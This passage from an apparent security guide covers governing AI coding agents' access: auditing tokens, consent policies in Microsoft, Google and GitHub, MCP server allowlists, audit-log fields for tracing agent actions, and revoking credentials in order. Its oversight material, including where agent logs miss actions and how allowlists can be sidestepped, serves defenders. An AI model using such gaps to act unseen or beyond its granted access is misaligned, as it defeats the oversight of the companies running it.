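| Expiry | None | Tokens after one hour; the whole grant on 30 April 2027 unless the owner renews it |
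| Decision | Revoke; replace with a fine-grained, read-only token for the warehouse repositories, valid until April | Renew; return Actions to read level; keep `dbm_read` for database faults |

The agent's own identity had also gained a permission it didn't need. In July, someone had given it write access to Actions so it could rerun a build, and then forgot about it. The reviewer noticed because diagnosing faults doesn't involve rerunning builds. In an ordinary review of the engineer's account, write access to code would have looked normal.

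The personal token's record took longer to complete. Only the engineer knew its purpose, and the scope `repo` doesn't show which repositories it covers, so an administrator had to look up the engineer's access. *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, from the consultancy Convective, recommends checking in the provider's system what a credential can reach and ignoring what the company issued it for. Convective also advises revoking any access nobody can justify before deciding what a new agent may do. If revoking access causes a fault, the cause is then easy to trace.

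The shop couldn't do this by hand for every personal grant. If its engineers had created all 2,400 possible grants and each took three minutes to check, one review would take 120 hours. A 2026 SANS Institute survey of more than 500 security professionals found that many organisations still rely on manual reviews, which can't keep up with large numbers of non-human accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. The shop would do better to cancel personal tokens that nobody has used for 90 days, move shared diagnostic work to the agent's own identity, and have people review what remains.

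## Rules for approving, logging and revoking agent connections

In the online shop's October review, the engineer's personal token had no recorded purpose or expiry date because nobody had asked for either when the engineer created it. A company can avoid this by setting rules for approving, logging and revoking agent connections.

Suppose a new engineer joins the checkout team in September 2026 and wants a coding agent that can read Datadog, the checkout repository on GitHub and the team's incident reports, which are shared documents.

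### Who can approve the connection

With default settings, the engineer could make some of these connections on their own. The table covers Microsoft and Google because most companies keep their documents with one or the other.

| System | What the engineer can approve alone | What someone else must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Most other permissions that let an application act for its user | Access to mail, calendars, chats, contacts, tasks and all files the engineer can open |
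| Google Workspace | Any third-party application | Nothing |
| GitHub, fine-grained token | Reading the company's public repositories | Access to its private repositories |
| GitHub, classic token | Everything the token's scopes allow | Nothing |
| GitHub Copilot, once the company has turned on MCP | Any MCP server | Nothing |

#### Documents in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace

Consent policies in Entra, Microsoft's login service, determine which applications an employee may approve. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, new customers start with a policy that Microsoft maintains. To read reports that colleagues have shared, the agent would need a permission such as `Files.Read.All`. That permission is on the policy's list of those employees may not approve, so an administrator would have to approve it. By default, Entra also requires an administrator to approve any request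 that looks risky, as Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings* explains.

Microsoft has tightened its default user consent settings twice in the past year or so. The first change covered email and Teams content (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025), and the second added contacts and tasks this summer (Microsoft, 2026). Both changes left existing consents in place, as does a company's change to its own settings, according to Microsoft's *Configure user consent*. An administrator who tightens the rules therefore still has to find and remove the older consents.

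Adding a stricter policy may also have no effect. If several policies apply to an employee, Entra allows a request when any one of them permits it, so the administrator has to remove the looser policy as well.

Google's default is much more permissive, because it lets employees connect any third-party application. An administrator can instead block every application the company hasn't configured and set an access level for each approved one. The "Specific Google data" level suits the checkout agent, because the administrator lists the exact scopes the agent may request. Google classes Drive's read-only scope as high-risk, along with scopes that allow changes. This seems right, because a misled agent can disclose a lot just by reading.

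Employees can ask for access to a blocked application if the administrator turns on requests. But the decision applies to everyone in the same organisational unit, such as a department, so approving one engineer's request could open the application to colleagues who never asked for it.

#### Tokens for GitHub

GitHub's defaults make the riskier token easier to get. A fine-grained token needs an organisation owner's approval before it can reach private repositories, and it must expire within 366 days. A classic token needs no approval and doesn't have to expire, according to GitHub's *Como configurar uma política de token de acesso pessoal para a organização*. An engineer would therefore wait longer for a token that can only read the checkout repository than for one that can change every repository the engineer can.

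The company should block classic tokens from its GitHub organisation before it asks engineers to use fine-grained ones. It should also have a second person check the organisation owners' tokens, because GitHub exempts those from approval.

The engineer could avoid a personal token by logging in to GitHub's hosted MCP server through OAuth. GitHub (2025) calls this more secure because the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically.

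#### Lists of permitted MCP servers

A company can also restrict which MCP servers its engineers' applications may use. In GitHub's older method, the company publishes a registry of approved servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) lists "Allow all" as the default for this method. Engineers can get around the registry by editing configuration files, according to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*.

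Since August, companies have had a stronger method. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes central lists of allowed and denied servers, which engineers can't override. The lists can identify a server in three ways:

- by web address, for a server that runs elsewhere
- by the exact command that starts it, for a server on the engineer's machine
- by name, which is only a convenience because users can rename servers

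If the software can't read or verify an entry, it blocks the server. But these lists work only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and the VS Code editor. GitHub notes that its general Copilot policy for MCP doesn't control GitHub's own server in Cursor, Windsurf or Claude. If the new engineer uses Claude Code, the shop needs a separate control for it. The engineer's token needs narrow permissions even for a permitted server.

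#### Changes after approval

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a connection can gain functions after approval, as Slack's and Miro's connectors did.

Datadog administrators can choose which scopes an OAuth application may have and turn off "Automatically allow new scopes", according to Datadog's *Mobile and Third-Party Access*. If the application later requests another scope, Datadog blocks it until an administrator agrees. This setting would not block a new tool that uses only the approved scopes.

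### What a log entry must show

In November, checkout's main alert stops firing. Datadog's log shows that someone edited the alert rule from the new engineer's account. To find out whether the engineer or the agent did it, and why, the shop needs six pieces of information:

| Field | Example | Datadog's log of MCP calls | GitHub's log of Copilot agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The new engineer | Yes | Yes |
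| Agent | One particular session of the coding agent | Links events from the same session | Marks the actor as an agent; gives a session number for events from a session |
| Client | Claude Code | Yes | Copilot |
| Tool or action | Edit an alert rule | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | The rule's identifier and its new threshold | Yes | Not among the main fields |
| Task | Find the cause of incident 212 | No | Not among the main fields |

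Datadog's log works well if the agent connects through Datadog's MCP server. To find changes, the investigator should search for entries marked `is_mcp_call:true`. skills.sh's *dd-audit-ai-activity* explains that a search for "MCP Server" events alone won't return these changes, because Datadog files each one under the type of resource that changed.

An agent that calls Datadog's API directly is much harder to trace. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* confirms that the log doesn't distinguish an outside agent's use of a key or token from any other use of it. If the new engineer used one key for both the agent and their own scripts, the shop couldn't tell whether the agent or a script had edited the alert. The shop should require agents to use the MCP server, or issue a separate key for each agent.

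Datadog logs its own agents' actions in a different format. When one of these agents acts for an employee, the log lists the agent as the user and puts the employee in a field called `delegator`. A search for the employee's ID alone would miss everything the agent did for them. The logs also don't include these fields yet for some agents, such as those that customers create in Datadog's Agent Builder.

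GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a filter for Copilot's activity over the last 180 days. The shop's reviews are slightly further apart than that, so it should export the entries. For other agents, the credential may be the best way to tell which agent acted. GitHub's *Security log events* lists fields for the token's ID and scopes, the OAuth application and the program that sent the request. If each agent has its own token, the token's ID can identify the agent. The shop should also check which read operations its log includes, because a diagnostic agent mostly reads data.

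#### Recording the task

The task is missing from the customer's log because the agent's application doesn't send it with the call. Confusingly, Datadog lists users' prompts among the data it may collect to improve its MCP server and keep for 120 days. Either way, Datadog doesn't list prompts among the fields in the customer's log.

Some GitHub customers can export the full text of Copilot requests and responses through a feature still in preview. The export could show what task the agent was working on, but it would also copy any password in the conversation into another log. It would be safer for the agent's application to store an incident number with each session. An investigator could then match the session to Datadog's entries without the company having to keep every conversation.

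The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. With the hash, a company could later check whether a particular log line was what the agent received, without having stored the line itself.

### Ending the connection in the right order

In December, the new engineer switches to the shop's shared diagnostic agent and no longer needs the coding agent's connection. Uninstalling the coding agent would leave its access in place, so an administrator has to remove each part of that access.

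| What to remove | How | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The grant | Revoke the engineer's approval; block the application if nobody should use it | Depends on the system; a changed Google setting can take up to 24 hours |
| 2. Refresh tokens | Cancel them at the system that issued them | The application can't get new access tokens from then on |
| 3. Issued access tokens | Cancel them if the system allows it | At once if the system checks each token with its issuer; otherwise when the token expires |
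| 4. Keys in local files | Revoke each key at GitHub or Datadog, then delete the file | When the system revokes the key |
| 5. Secrets the agent may have read | Replace each secret and disable the old one | When the old secret stops working |

Revocation starts with the grant because an application with a valid grant can keep obtaining tokens. In Datadog, revoking one person's grant removes their access to the application, but they can approve it again. Disabling the application stops anyone from doing so. In Google Workspace, an administrator can restrict a whole service such as Drive, which cancels the tokens of every application that the company hasn't marked as trusted. This is useful after a breach, but it could stop tools that other teams depend on.

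Revoking a grant usually cancels its refresh tokens too, but the shop should confirm this with each vendor. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't specify how servers must refresh, revoke or limit the reuse of tokens. Access tokens already issued are the least predictable part, because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time. A copied token may therefore keep working until it expires, often about an hour after it was issued.

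A new GitHub policy on token lifetimes stops existing tokens that break the rule from accessing the shop's organisation, but it doesn't revoke them, so they remain valid elsewhere. SSH keys, which engineers use to download and upload code, keep working even after the shop blocks the token used to create them, so the administrator has to look for these keys separately.

#### When to replace secrets

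The last step, replacing the secrets the agent has read, takes the most work. If the agent read the checkout function's settings and they contained the database password, revoking the agent's tokens doesn't change that password. After its April breach, Vercel told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting a project or account, because those secrets could still open other systems after the deletion.

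Replacing a database password means updating every program that uses it, and a mistake can cause an outage. For a routine removal, the shop could replace only the secrets the agent appears to have received, based on its logs. If someone has stolen the token, the shop should replace the most powerful secrets at the same time as the first step, because a thief can use a copied password without the agent's connection.

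Changing the engineer's password isn't enough, because stolen OAuth tokens can keep working after the change. *The modern attack chain* (Rajan Kapoor, Help Net Security, 2026), an article sponsored by the security company Material Security, reports that attackers used such tokens at both Composio and Vercel.

### What official and expert guidance asks for

The NSA's guidance is the most practical official advice on MCP. It recommends detailed logs, an inventory of agents and tools, strict limits on what each tool can reach, and a proxy that restricts outgoing connections. It also advises regular network scans for unapproved MCP servers. Such a scan could find a server on an engineer's machine, but it would miss the chat assistant that the previous engineer abandoned in April, because its connections run from the vendor's servers. The shop would have to look for those connections in the lists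 of access grants at Google, GitHub and Datadog.

For private data, the NSA prefers MCP servers that a company runs locally. GitHub promotes its hosted server because OAuth avoids long-lived personal tokens. The NSA's advice makes most sense when an outside company would receive the data by hosting the server. GitHub already has the company's code, so using its hosted server doesn't share the code with anyone new, and a local server could leave a token on the engineer's laptop.

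OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one list for MCP and another for non-human identities, meaning the accounts and keys that programs use. According to Dhamsania, the MCP list ranks token mismanagement and secret exposure first. The 2025 list for non-human identities starts with improper offboarding, the failure to remove an account or key that is no longer needed, and also includes excessive permissions and long-lived secrets. The new engineer's connection could have all of these problems even if no attacker misleads the agent.

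Dhamsania also cites a comparison of NSA's guidance with OWASP's MCP list. Two of the list's ten risks are in text that an agent reads, and the other eight are in credentials, permissions and other infrastructure. A company that works only on detecting prompt injection would therefore neglect most of the list, though these counts don't show which risks do the most damage.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper and asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper covers how to identify an agent, limit its authority and link its actions to a person. Companies can use it to see how standards may develop, but it doesn't give them a rule to follow in December.

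NSA, OWASP and NIST all treat an agent as something with an identity and credentials that a company must manage. They differ mainly in purpose. NSA advises on deployment, OWASP ranks risks and NIST is exploring standards.

Sources agree less about gateways. NSA suggests ordinary proxies for several purposes, but describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. Dhamsania overstates this position in writing that Microsoft and NSA both recommend a layer in front of every server for identity, permissions and logs. A gateway may still be worth having, but the shop shouldn't rely on it as the only check.

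### Central approval or self-service

Official advice conflicts on whether employees should be allowed to approve applications. Maester, a tool for checking Microsoft security settings, cites both positions. The baseline from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, allows only administrators to approve third-party applications. Microsoft recommends letting employees approve selected permissions for applications from verified publishers.

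The Vercel breach strongly supports CISA's position on central approval, because one employee's consent to an outside tool gave the attacker a way in. Central approval also creates a record of who asked for the connection and why. When engineers approve their own connections, there is often no such record, and no clear owner once the engineer changes teams.

But an administrator's approval can be a weak safeguard. The administrator sees an application's name and a list of scopes, and may know less about the task than the engineer does. If the shop's engineers requested all 2,400 possible connections, the administrators would probably start approving them without checking, as the warehouse manager did with the access review.

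An engineer who has to wait for an organisation owner to approve a connection while payments are failing may paste the logs into a personal chatbot instead. Okta's survey showed that unapproved AI use is common, but it didn't compare companies with strict and loose rules, so it can't show whether strict rules cause that use.

#### Pre-approved read-only connections

A middle course is to approve a few standard connections in advance and let any eligible engineer use them at once. With six systems and two AI clients, the shop would have 12 combinations to examine instead of a separate request from each engineer. It could set them up like this:

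- In Google Workspace, the approved application gets only the read-only scopes it needs.
- In Datadog, an administrator turns off the MCP server's write tools or restricts what each AI client can do.
- On GitHub, engineers use an application with read-only permissions. GitHub's approval setting for fine-grained tokens applies to all of them, so the shop can't waive approval only for those that read.
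- In Copilot, the list of permitted MCP servers contains the servers for these systems.

The company should introduce these limits when no incident is under way. When an administrator disables a scope for a Datadog application, for example, every existing authorisation that includes that scope stops working until the user approves the application again.

Any connection that writes, sends data outside the company or reads payroll would still need individual approval. The engineer on call also needs a quick way to give the agent more read access during an incident, such as a team lead's approval that lasts a few hours. Otherwise, an agent that could see only checkout would miss the finance team's database lock again.

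GitHub similarly recommends that companies keep MCP on and restrict it to an approved list if necessary. But it gives no evidence that this reduces unapproved use, and there seems to be no published comparison of pre-approved connections with either central approval or self-service. The evidence for pre-approved connections is indirect. Senja and colleagues' agent found the cause of all ten test faults using read-only access, so a read-only connection can be useful enough that engineers have less reason to avoid it.

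The shop could test this itself over a few months by recording how long engineers wait for access during incidents and how often they ask for more than the standard connection. Google's list of applications that have accessed company data would show whether engineers still connect unapproved tools, although it can take up to two days to update and doesn't cover personal accounts. If unapproved tools remained common and engineers rarely had to wait, the standard connections might lack something engineers need, and the shop should ask what it is before tightening the rules.
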